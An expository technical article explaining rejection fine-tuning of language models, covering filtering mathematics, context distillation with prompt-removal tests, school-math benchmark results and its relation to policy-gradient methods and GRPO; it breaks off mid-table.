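# Rejection fine-tuning: training language models on their filtered successes, and whether the gains stay when prompts and memory are removed

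## How rejection fine-tuning works and how to test where a gain resides

In rejection fine-tuning, a developer has a language model attempt each task several times, discards the attempts that fail a check, and trains a model to reproduce the rest. Developers use it for mathematics, programming and, increasingly, agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands or searching the web and reading the results.

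A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, someone has to supply the target text, and writing one good solution to a hard problem may take hours. Checking a solution usually takes far less time. Rejection fine-tuning needs only the tasks and a way to check solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only these too, and it also samples outputs from the model, but it then raises or lowers their probability according to a score. A later section compares the two methods on the same tasks.

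Many models perform best with help in the prompt, such as hints, notes from earlier attempts or written rules. A developer can train a model on successes it reached with such help, but a higher score after training does not show whether the model will still succeed without the help. The gain may be in the model's weights, or the model may only have become better at using the notes.

### The procedure

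The abbreviation RFT comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2023), where it stands for rejection sampling fine-tuning. A 2022 method called STaR had already trained models on their own correct solutions. RFT can also stand for reinforcement fine-tuning, a different method that runs reinforcement learning against a grader without building a set of accepted examples for the model to imitate.

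The algorithm has five steps.

1. For each task, sample N outputs from a model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run the check on every output and discard the failures.
3. Remove near-duplicates and, if easy tasks would otherwise dominate, cap the number of outputs per task.
4. Fine-tune a model on the remaining pairs of task and output.
5. Optionally, return to step 1 with the trained model as the new sampler.

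Yuan and colleagues drew 100 solutions for each school mathematics problem. They discarded any with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. This last step removed most of the correct solutions. A model with 7 billion parameters produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which only 5.25 were distinct. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7, of which only 2.78 were distinct. Keeping the duplicates made training longer and left accuracy about the same, so they seem to have added little.

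For an agent, the filter accepts or rejects whole trajectories, each the full record of one attempt with its reasoning, actions and tool results. *WebResearcher* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept a web-research trajectory only if its final answer exactly matched the reference. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather questions, required full credit for the answer, at least one call to the tool that the question requires, and a valid output format. Trajectories in which the model fixed an error in its own code could still pass. It kept at most two trajectories per question, preferring those with fewer errors and fewer turns. A 4-billion-parameter model met the conditions of full credit and tool use in 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model.

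*daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 twice on 1,181 of its own trajectories, once with the filter and once without. Training on filtered trajectories raised the model's average score over a set of benchmarks slightly, from 0.405 to 0.421, while training on unfiltered ones lowered it to 0.205. In this experiment, the filter mostly prevented training from making the model worse.

Training on the accepted outputs uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For a task x and an accepted output y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

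−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the model's probability for the next token given everything before it. Lowering the loss makes each accepted token more probable. An agent's trajectory also contains text that the model did not write, and developers usually leave that text out of the sum. In *ActICL* (2026), prompts, images and tool outputs serve as input only, and the loss covers just the newly generated tokens.

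Small choices about which tokens count toward the loss can have large effects. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) at first left out the token that marks the end of an answer. The model no longer learned when to end its answers, 36% of its validation answers hit the length limit, and the runs had to be restarted. Other papers exclude tokens on purpose. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the standard filter threw away about 61% of the collected runs, although in 20 failed runs checked by hand, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. It therefore used a second model to mark the bad steps and trained on the good ones. The open-weight model *GLM-5* (2026) was trained in a similar way. Its training trajectories keep the erroneous segments, so that the model has the errors in context when it learns to recover from them, but the loss excludes those segments.

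### What the filter does to the distribution

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the sampling model produces output y on task x. Let r(x,y) be 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. The model's success rate on the task is then p(x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y), summed over all outputs, and the accepted outputs follow the distribution

q(y|x) = π(y|x) r(x,y) / p(x).

The filter sets the probability of failed outputs to zero and multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, 1/p(x). This factor is 5 for a task that the model solves 20% of the time and 50 for one that it solves 2% of the time. Because the factor is the same for every passing output, the proportions among them don't change. If a third of the model's correct answers came from a lucky guess or a faulty argument, a third of the training data will too, unless the check also covers the reasoning. The filter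 can't add new outputs, so any output that the sampler never produces is missing from q.

Easy tasks contribute more samples to the training data than hard ones. With N = 8 samples per task, a task with a 20% success rate yields at least one accepted sample with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83, compared with 1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.15 for a task with a 2% success rate. The expected numbers of accepted samples are 1.6 and 0.16, so without a cap the easier task gets ten times the weight. A task that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 7.2 samples on average. A cap of two accepted samples per task reduces this imbalance, but tasks that yielded no accepted samples are still missing from the data.

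In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. Their small starting model, Qwen3-8B, was right 1.2% of the time, so a filter would have kept almost nothing. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by a stronger model, Kimi K3, which raised accuracy to 31.0%. They then sampled eight attempts per training reaction from the fine-tuned model. The filter kept 47,492 examples, covering 19,668 of the 40,000 reactions (49%). If every reaction had been equally likely to succeed, at 31% per attempt, eight attempts would have covered about 95% of them, so the successes must have been concentrated on part of the set. Training on the kept examples added 7.9 percentage points.

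A stronger student had the opposite problem. After the same first stage, a 27-billion-parameter model got 85.8% of its samples right, so plain filtering would mostly have retrained it on reactions it had already mastered. Aneesh and colleagues shifted the data towards reactions that the model solved in some but not all of the eight attempts. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, applies a stricter version of this rule and drops every question that the agent answers correctly in all four runs or in none.

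The formula also implies that if training reproduced q perfectly on some task, the model would pass the check every time, and filtering its outputs again in step 5 would change nothing. Further rounds can help because real training reproduces q imperfectly and because it generalises. After learning from similar tasks, the model may produce an accepted sample in the second round for a task that gave none in the first.

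### Samples from the model itself and from a teacher

In the self-sampled form, a model learns from its own outputs. In *ActICL*, for example, each model trained on about 4,000 accepted trajectories of its own. In the teacher-sampled form, a stronger model produces the outputs. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines rejection fine-tuning this way, with a model such as GPT-4 writing the candidates. In *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three agent programs, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B trained on the 40,820 successful trajectories.

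The filter works the same way in both cases, but π in the formula refers to a different model in each. Self-sampled data are on-policy, at least in the first round, because the model being trained generated them. Training on them shifts probability among behaviours the model already has. In the chemistry experiment, the most common answer among nine samples per question from the 8-billion-parameter model, before any self-training, did at least as well as a single answer from the final model in eight of the ten larger reaction classes. Self-training had mainly made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already reach.

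Teacher-sampled data are off-policy and can contain knowledge that the student lacks, as the jump from 1.2% to 31.0% suggests. They also carry the teacher's habits. Before training, the student, Qwen3-8B, reconsidered its reasoning in every answer, with phrases such as "wait". Such phrases appeared in only 11% of the training texts sampled from Kimi K3, and in 13% of the student's answers after it was trained on those texts.

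### Where developers use it now

Both forms appear in recent technical reports. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, puts self-sampled rejection fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage produces a model that reasons well. The developers sample four answers per query from this model and filter them by correctness, by a second model's judgement of the reasoning, and by whether the four answers agree. About a million examples remain. The developers use them to fine-tune the earlier pre-trained checkpoint rather than the model that generated them, because they expect a model at the end of reinforcement learning to have a narrow range of outputs. The second stage of reinforcement learning then starts from the fine-tuned model. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on recommendation, uses accepted trajectories from several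 specialist models to merge their skills into one model.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is trained on output from teacher models. Its competitive programming data consist of 3.5 million reasoning traces, rejection-sampled from the open model GPT-OSS-120B. For GPU programs, the developers generated several candidates per task, rejected those that failed to compile or gave wrong numbers, and kept the fastest of the rest. For software repair, they also removed attempts that showed bad habits, such as editing code without running the tests. Such an attempt can still complete the task, and a student model trained on it would copy the habit along with the solution.

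### Help when sampling, when training and when testing

The prompt can include help when the model generates samples, when the developer trains the model on them, and when someone tests the result. These three choices are independent, and an experiment is hard to interpret without knowing all of them.

Adding help c to the prompt during sampling changes which outputs reach the filter. The accepted outputs then follow π(y|x,c) r(x,y) / p(x,c), where the success rate p(x,c) is higher than it was without help. Suppose a page of notes raises the success rate on a task from 2% to 30%. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts then rises from 15% to 94%, so a task that would probably have been missing from the training data is almost certainly in it.

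The developer must then decide what to do with the notes in the training examples. Keeping them trains the model to produce y given x and c. The model can learn to use notes better, but the loss doesn't train it to work without them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) contains a large data set of this kind. One copy of a model, the student, attempted science questions while another copy, the teacher, could see the reference answer and gave hints until the student answered correctly. The 565,699 resulting dialogues keep the hints as the teacher's messages, and the training targets are the student's turns.

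Hiding the notes means deleting c and training the model to produce the same y from x alone. The loss then falls only if the weights come to supply what the notes supplied. The chemistry experiment did this in its first stage, where Kimi K3 saw the recorded product while it wrote each explanation, and the student had to learn to reach that product from the ingredients. But if an output refers to the notes or uses a fact found only there, training on it teaches the model to cite a text it cannot see or to make up such facts.

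Training with the help hidden is a case of context distillation, in which a student model that does not see some context learns to behave like a teacher that does. In the simplest version, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the same model is both teacher and student. It answers a query with the context in its prompt, and is then trained to give that answer from the query alone. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) traces early work on the method to 2021 and 2022. That work used a fixed context, such as a set of principles or a persona, and later versions extended the method to the teacher's reasoning. Rejection fine-tuning with hidden help adds a check on correctness, which context distillation does not need.

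The student can also write the training text itself. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes an answer without the context. The teacher, which has the context, then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student practice in continuing from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get from training only on the teacher's text. In the paper's experiments, this on-policy version usually scored somewhat higher than the older one.

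### The removal test, the practice control and the retained share

The removal test evaluates the trained model with the help taken out of its prompt. To interpret the score, the developer needs the trained model's score with the help put back and the base model's scores with and without it. The developer also trains another model, the practice control, in the same way but on successes that the sampler reached without help. The invented figures below give percentages of tasks solved.

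| Model | Notes absent | Notes present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 60 |
| Trained on successes reached with notes, notes hidden | 50 | 62 |
| Practice control | 35 | optional |

The retained share is the part of the improvement due to the help that remains in the removal test:

retained share = (trained without help − base without help) / (base with help − base without help).

Notes raise the base model's score from 20 to 60, a gain of 40 points. After training, the model scores 50 without notes, so it retains (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75% of that gain.

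However, the 30 points may not all come from the notes. Training on successes of any kind makes a model more reliable and teaches it the format of the task. In the table, the practice control gains 15 points without any exposure to the notes, so half of the apparent retention comes from practice. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, recommend more generally that a claim about one source of supervision be tested against a rival source of equal volume and equal training budget.

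Models trained on aided and unaided successes are hard to compare on equal amounts of data, because sampling without help yields fewer successes, and on easier tasks. A developer can give both models the same number of examples and let the tasks differ, which counts access to harder tasks as part of the help's contribution. Alternatively, both models can train only on tasks that the sampler solved both with and without help. This isolates the effect of the advice's content but discards the tasks on which the advice mattered most. The two comparisons can give different results. Both should use new test tasks, since a model may have memorised solutions to its training tasks.

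The cell with the notes put back helps show whether training replaced the notes or taught the model to use them. Luo and colleagues propose a calculation for two components of an agent that change together, and it also applies to weights and notes. It is the gain from training when the notes are present minus the gain when they are absent. In the table this is (62 − 60) − (50 − 20) = −28. A strongly negative number means that training has largely replaced the notes. A hypothetical model trained with the notes in view might score 25 without them and 75 with them, which gives (75 − 60) − (25 − 20) = +10 and a retained share of 12.5%. That model has learned to use notes, and a test with the notes present would rank it above the one in the table.

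Restoring the help to the prompt can even lower accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train system prompts, game hints and mathematics advice into models in 14 configurations. In eight of them, accuracy fell when the original context returned to the prompt, and some answers that had been correct became wrong. In some of the others the context still helped, which Wang and colleagues interpret as incomplete learning. They attribute the harm to the loss, which constrains the student only when the context is absent. Rejection fine-tuning with hidden help also trains the model only without the context, so it could fail in the same way, which matters if a developer plans to include the notes in only some prompts.

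A retained share can exceed 100%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the base model that Ye and colleagues used solved 9.4% of the test games without notes and 48.4% with notes from earlier games in its prompt. After the older, off-policy form of context distillation, it solved 51.6% without notes, a retained share of 108%. Training must have contributed something beyond what the notes did in the prompt, but without a practice control we can't tell how much.

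The ratio also becomes unstable when the help raised the score only slightly, which is why Luo and colleagues advise reporting the raw scores beside it. In one of the mathematics experiments by Ye and colleagues, the base model scored 75.0. Three different sets of notes raised that to 77.6 on average, with a spread of 1.1 points, and the trained model reached 79.7 without notes. The retained share is 181%, but it would be 127% if the score with notes were 1.1 points higher and 313% if it were 1.1 points lower.

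## School mathematics: filtered samples against human-written solutions

Researchers developed rejection fine-tuning largely on school mathematics, where a program can check a solution by comparing its final number with the correct answer. The usual benchmark was GSM8K, a set of 7,473 training and 1,319 test word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. Each training problem comes with a solution written by a person, so researchers can also compare rejection fine-tuning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the human-written solutions.

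### STaR and reasoning written with the answer in view

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a prompt containing about ten worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer once for every training question. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then had the new model attempt all the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy levelled off.

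The loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues added a step they called rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the model reached that answer, they added the reasoning to the training set without the mark, as if the model had found it unaided.

| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without rationalization | STaR with rationalization |
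|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, rationalization raised the share of training questions with accepted reasoning from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy rose by 3.7 points. On GSM8K, rationalization supplied accepted reasoning for only 0.5% of the problems. Accuracy there rose by 0.6 points, or eight test problems, and the version with rationalization also ran for ten more rounds.

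In the terms of the previous section, the marked answer is the help, the training examples omit it, and STaR without rationalization is the practice control. The 3.7-point difference therefore estimates how much the help added on CommonsenseQA, although it also includes the effect of a larger training set. A retained share would be meaningless here, because a model that can see the answer can score close to 100% by copying it.

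In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues left the mark in part of the training data so that the model would keep its ability to rationalize. The model seems to have learned that the marked answer was always right. Asked where a man was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport but then gave the marked answer, the train station.

### Several solutions to the same problem

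STaR's baseline was trained on answers alone, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared filtered samples with human-written solutions, using LLaMA models of several sizes. They first fine-tuned each model on the human solutions to GSM8K and sampled new solutions from it. They then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the human solutions and the accepted samples together. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

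| Model | Human solutions only | With the model's own samples | With samples pooled from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 59.3 | not run | 59.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 63.2 | not run | 62.3 |

Training on a model's own samples added about five or six points at 7 and 13 billion parameters and nothing at 33 billion. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lack of gain at 33 billion to the small number of distinct solutions that model produced, having largely memorised the human ones. It did gain about two points from the pooled samples, all of which came from smaller models. This suggests that it was limited by its own samples rather than by its capacity to learn from more data.

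Two solutions count as distinct even if they differ only in the order of the terms. One problem asks what a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Of five accepted solutions, two work out 20 cents a minute and multiply by 50, one converts the time to 0.83 of an hour, and two put the whole calculation into one expression. The two per-minute solutions count as distinct because one has 0.2 × 50 and the other 50 × 0.2. The average of 5.25 distinct solutions per problem therefore overstates how many different methods the model used. Yuan and colleagues count the reorderings on purpose, since a model trained on only one solution per problem can hardly learn that the order can vary.

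A new problem improves a model more than a new solution to a problem already in the training set. Training on all of the human-solved problems instead of half improved Yuan and colleagues' smallest LLaMA model by 5.0 points. Sampling 100 solutions per problem made the training set more than six times as large but improved the same model by only 5.8 points. Twelve samples per problem gave nearly the same accuracy as 100 (41.6% compared with 41.7%), because most further samples repeat a solution already found.

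Pooling avoids this by combining samples from models that tend to produce different solutions. The four models of 7 and 13 billion parameters together produced 12.84 distinct solutions per problem. Adding the 33-billion-parameter model's samples raised this only to 13.65 and barely changed accuracy. Part of the benefit probably comes from training weaker models on stronger models' solutions, since the weakest of the four gained 7.6 points over training on its own samples and the strongest gained 0.6. Pooling did not improve the models of 65 and 70 billion parameters. Their scores dropped slightly, but the drops are within the margin of error, which is about 1.3 points for each score on a test of 1,319 problems.

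### Samples in place of human solutions

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) left human solutions out of the training set. Its method, ReST-EM, repeats the sampling and filtering for several rounds and fine-tunes the base model afresh in each round. Google's PaLM 2 models performed better when trained on filtered samples than on human solutions, both on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on APPS, a set of programming tasks.

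The samples outnumbered the human solutions because each problem could contribute up to ten of them. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems and trained one model on a single human solution to each and another on a single correct sample for each. The model trained on samples still performed better, which cannot be explained by the variety of having several samples per problem. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

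In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation by instructing a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, to rewrite the human solutions to MATH in its own words and add nothing. Gemma-2-9B reached 30% accuracy after training on the originals, 37% on the rewritten versions and 34% on the larger model's own correct solutions. For Gemma-2-2B, the rewriting raised accuracy from 17% to 20%. These are the best scores from each training run, so they all overstate accuracy. The rewriting made the solutions only slightly more probable under the small model (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87), so it may have helped in some other way, for example by making the layout more regular.

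Singh and colleagues found that gains grew slightly with model size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that they shrank. Two differences between the studies could explain this. MATH is much harder than GSM8K, so even the larger PaLM 2 model had room to improve. Singh and colleagues also drew their first samples from a model prompted with a few examples, while Yuan and colleagues sampled from models that had already been trained on the human solutions to the same problems and could repeat them.

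### Repeated rounds and overfitting

The name ReST-EM refers to expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps, each of which improves a lower bound on the quantity of interest. Here that quantity is the log of the success rate p(x). For any distribution q that gives probability only to passing outputs,

log p(x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) log [π(y|x) / q(y|x)],

summed over outputs y. The two sides are equal when q is the filtered distribution of the previous section, which is what sampling and filtering produce. Fine-tuning on those samples then raises the right-hand side, and the success rate has to rise with it. With exact optimisation and enough samples, a round can therefore never lower the average log success rate on the training problems.

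This guarantee does not extend to new problems. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, while accuracy on the MATH test problems improved only a little after the first round. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy. APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to this smaller set.

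A developer could instead draw the same number of samples in one large round. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. Singh and colleagues conclude that repetition helps, but the runs were too expensive to repeat, and 1.6 points is a small margin for single runs. There is better evidence for the precaution of restarting from the base model each round. Continuing from the previous round's model gave similar results on APPS but clearly worse ones on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training set.

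### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A filter that compares final answers also accepts solutions that reach the right number by mistake. Yuan and colleagues give an example from GSM8K about a German class with 8 students. Another 8 become interested, a quarter of the new students drop out, and 2 more people leave, so 12 remain. After several more changes the answer is 19. One accepted solution subtracts a quarter of all 16 students instead of a quarter of the 8 new ones and omits the 2 who left, but still arrives at 12 because the errors cancel. Another has 66 students at a point where there should be 76, then adds 10 for no reason. Both passed the calculation check because the arithmetic in each step is correct. The sampler had already been trained on the human solution to this problem, so it may have memorized the answer and generated steps to reach it.

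Such false positives are common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to judge samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models correctly answered 80% of 146 harder, olympiad-type problems, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only half of those correct answers. False positives seem to become more common as problems get harder, even when a model learns only from valid derivations. The model in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) was trained this way on grade-school problems. Its reasoning was invalid in 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and in 31.6% on problems with 23.

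*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that drawing more samples does not help. Scoring the reasoning with a second model can remove some of the flawed solutions. In *Beyond Correctness*, discarding the lowest-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the flawed share fell only from 26% to about 18%.

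Rationalization can make this problem worse. The prompt includes the answer that the filter checks for, so a match no longer shows that the reasoning led to that answer. Singh and colleagues tried rationalization and dropped it after it produced many more false positives. Any hint that reveals what the filter checks carries the same risk.

Flawed reasoning does harm training if there is enough of it. Chandra and colleagues took a set of correct-answer solutions and replaced some or all of them with solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH was 12% before any training. After training, it was 23% with none of these replacements, 18% when they made up a quarter of the set, and 8% when they made up all of it. However, the final answer is a poor guide to which solutions are that bad. Chandra and colleagues read twenty solutions from Gemma-2-27B, ten with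 right answers and ten with wrong ones. Four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems.

### Using the failed attempts

If many incorrect solutions contain mostly good reasoning, discarding them wastes useful training data. To measure this loss, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They then fine-tuned several base models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics tests, models trained only on incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the improvement that correct ones brought. They also improved on the training problems. A 4-billion-parameter base model gained 21.5 points on problems for which it had seen only incorrect solutions, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct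 ones.

The filter matters more on other tasks. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Chandra and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B solved 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on incorrect ones. In the agent experiment of the previous section, training on unfiltered trajectories halved the model's score. Imitating failures indiscriminately is therefore risky. Reinforcement learning instead uses them to make similar outputs less likely, as the next section describes.

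Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, keep the imitation but show the model that the failures are failures. Their method, TrajFusion, joins one or more wrong solutions and a correct one into a single training text, with a short remark after each wrong attempt that it needs correcting. A teacher model attempts each problem 16 times. If r is the share of attempts that fail and u the number of different wrong answers, the text includes

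k = min(k_max, ⌊α r u⌋)

wrong solutions, where α and k_max are constants and the brackets mean rounding down. A problem with no failures gives k = 0 and an ordinary rejection fine-tuning example. For the rest, the method starts with the most frequent wrong answers and takes the shortest solution that led to each. The loss covers the whole text, including the mistakes, which the developers of GLM-5 chose to leave out.

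The comparison used the same problems and the same correct solutions for both methods. The figures are average accuracies over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Training examples | Rejection fine-tuning | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2 | 52.3 |

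The advantage shrinks with more data but does not disappear. Varied mistakes helped more than repeated ones. With the same number of wrong solutions per example, LLaMA3-8B solved 43.2% of MATH problems when those solutions ended in different answers and 40.7% when they all ended in the most common one. On the AIME 2024 competition, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions averaged 40.8% over 16 attempts, compared with 36.7% for rejection fine-tuning. With short solutions, both methods averaged 15.6%.

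These results do not show that a failed attempt is the best use of the extra text. The baseline trained on one correct solution per problem, while TrajFusion's examples were longer. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that adding a second, different correct solution would also have helped, but Deng and colleagues did not compare this with adding a failed attempt. A model trained on fused texts may also make several attempts within one answer at test time, which could explain some of the gain.

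### How far the early results hold for present models

GSM8K no longer leaves much room for improvement. Qwen2.5-1.5B, far smaller than any model Yuan and colleagues trained, solved 69% of it before any fine-tuning, and Chandra and colleagues gained little by training it on either human or model-written solutions. The method continues to work on harder problems where models still fail. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each problem, criticise its answer and try again. They then trained it on a filtered mixture in which half the examples began with a wrong answer. Its accuracy rose from 6.7% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 (from two to five of the 30 problems) and from 74.2% to 75.4% on the easier MATH-500.

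Model-written solutions still have an advantage over human-written ones in newer models, but adding new problems matters less, at least when a model learns long reasoning from a teacher. Yu and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with 500 problems and 128 samples each as with 16,000 problems and 4 samples each. They also saw gains from training on problems that the base model already solved at least seven times out of eight. They explain that recent base models already have most of the mathematical knowledge they need, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it in long, orderly steps.

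If that is right, success in school mathematics is weak evidence that gains will stay when the removed prompt or memory supplied facts. A model can learn a habit of reasoning from almost any set of solutions, but learning the contents of a particular note requires examples that depend on it.

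## Rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Given the same problems and the same check, reinforcement learning usually produces a more accurate model than rejection fine-tuning, but its lead varies with how often the developer draws new samples. In a 2025 comparison, both methods sampled from the current model throughout training, and the best version of rejection fine-tuning came within a point of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In an October 2026 experiment, rejection fine-tuning sampled only once and scored 8 to 11 points below reinforcement learning. Both methods begin with the same update but then diverge, as the mathematics shows.

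### The first update is a policy gradient

Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. A policy-gradient algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning that follows the gradient of the expected reward, which for a pass/fail check is the success rate p(x). Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇p(x) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = p(x) · E_q[∇log π(y|x)],

where E_q is the average over the accepted outputs.

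Fine-tuning on an accepted output y moves the weights along ∇log π(y|x), because the loss is −log π(y|x). If the model solves task x with probability p(x), N samples yield N·p(x) accepted outputs on average, and the sum of their gradients averages N·∇p(x). The first update of rejection fine-tuning is therefore a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the repeated form of the method in the same way.

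Training on an equal number of accepted outputs per task removes the factor p(x) and leaves

E_q[∇log π(y|x)] = ∇p(x) / p(x) = ∇log p(x).

Training then raises the average logarithm of the success rate. On that scale, an improvement from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 45% to 90%. The cap on samples per task therefore changes what the training optimises.

### What changes when the samples are old

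The match with the policy gradient holds only while the samples come from the model being trained, π. After the first update, they come from an older model, π₀. Let w = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of an output. The true gradient of the success rate weights each accepted sample by w, while ordinary fine-tuning still weights it by 1.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show what fine-tuning optimises in this situation. For any positive w, w ≥ 1 + log w, so

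p(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) r(x,y) w ≥ Σ π₀(y|x) r(x,y) log π(y|x) + constant.

The sum on the right is the fine-tuning objective, so fine-tuning on filtered samples raises a lower bound on the success rate. The two sides are equal when w = 1 for every accepted output, and the bound gets looser as the model moves away from π₀. Suppose training has cut the probability of one accepted solution to a tenth of its original value. The solution now contributes 0.1 of its former amount to the success rate, but the bound counts it as 1 + log 0.1 = −1.30. Fine-tuning therefore pushes strongly to raise its probability again, even if the model now solves the task in a better way. Any distribution over correct answers gives a success rate of 100%, but the fine-tuning loss is lowest only at the filtered distribution q, in which each correct answer has the same share of the probability that it had among correct answers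 under π₀.

Multiplying each sample's loss by w would restore the true gradient, but w is very noisy for long outputs. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, w is about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore use a moderated weight based on a distribution they can keep close to π₀. Their version reached 66.7% on AIME 2024 and did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

Old successes are at least safe to train on. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that an objective built only from successes has a ceiling, since log π can't rise above 0. But the log-probability of a failed output can fall without limit, and an algorithm that keeps pushing it down can ruin the model. Reinforcement learning algorithms that use failures therefore draw fresh samples often, and most also clip the update, which means they stop rewarding a change once w leaves a narrow range such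 as 0.8 to 1.2.

### What GRPO adds

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of outputs for each task and scores each output against the rest of its group. Its weight in the update, the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In a group of eight samples with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct sample has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two successes more probable and the six failures less probable. With seven correct samples, the advantages are +0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the single failure, so the failure has the largest weight of any sample in the update. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the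 update. PPO, an older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean.

With unlimited fresh samples, training on the failures too would add nothing. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over those outputs is zero. With the small groups used in practice, the subtraction helps by reducing the noise in each update and pushing the model directly away from sampled failures.

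Dividing by the standard deviation changes the expected gradient because it changes how much each task counts. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies ∇p(x), assuming groups large enough to estimate the success rate well.

| Success rate on the task | All accepted samples | Equal number per task | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
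| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

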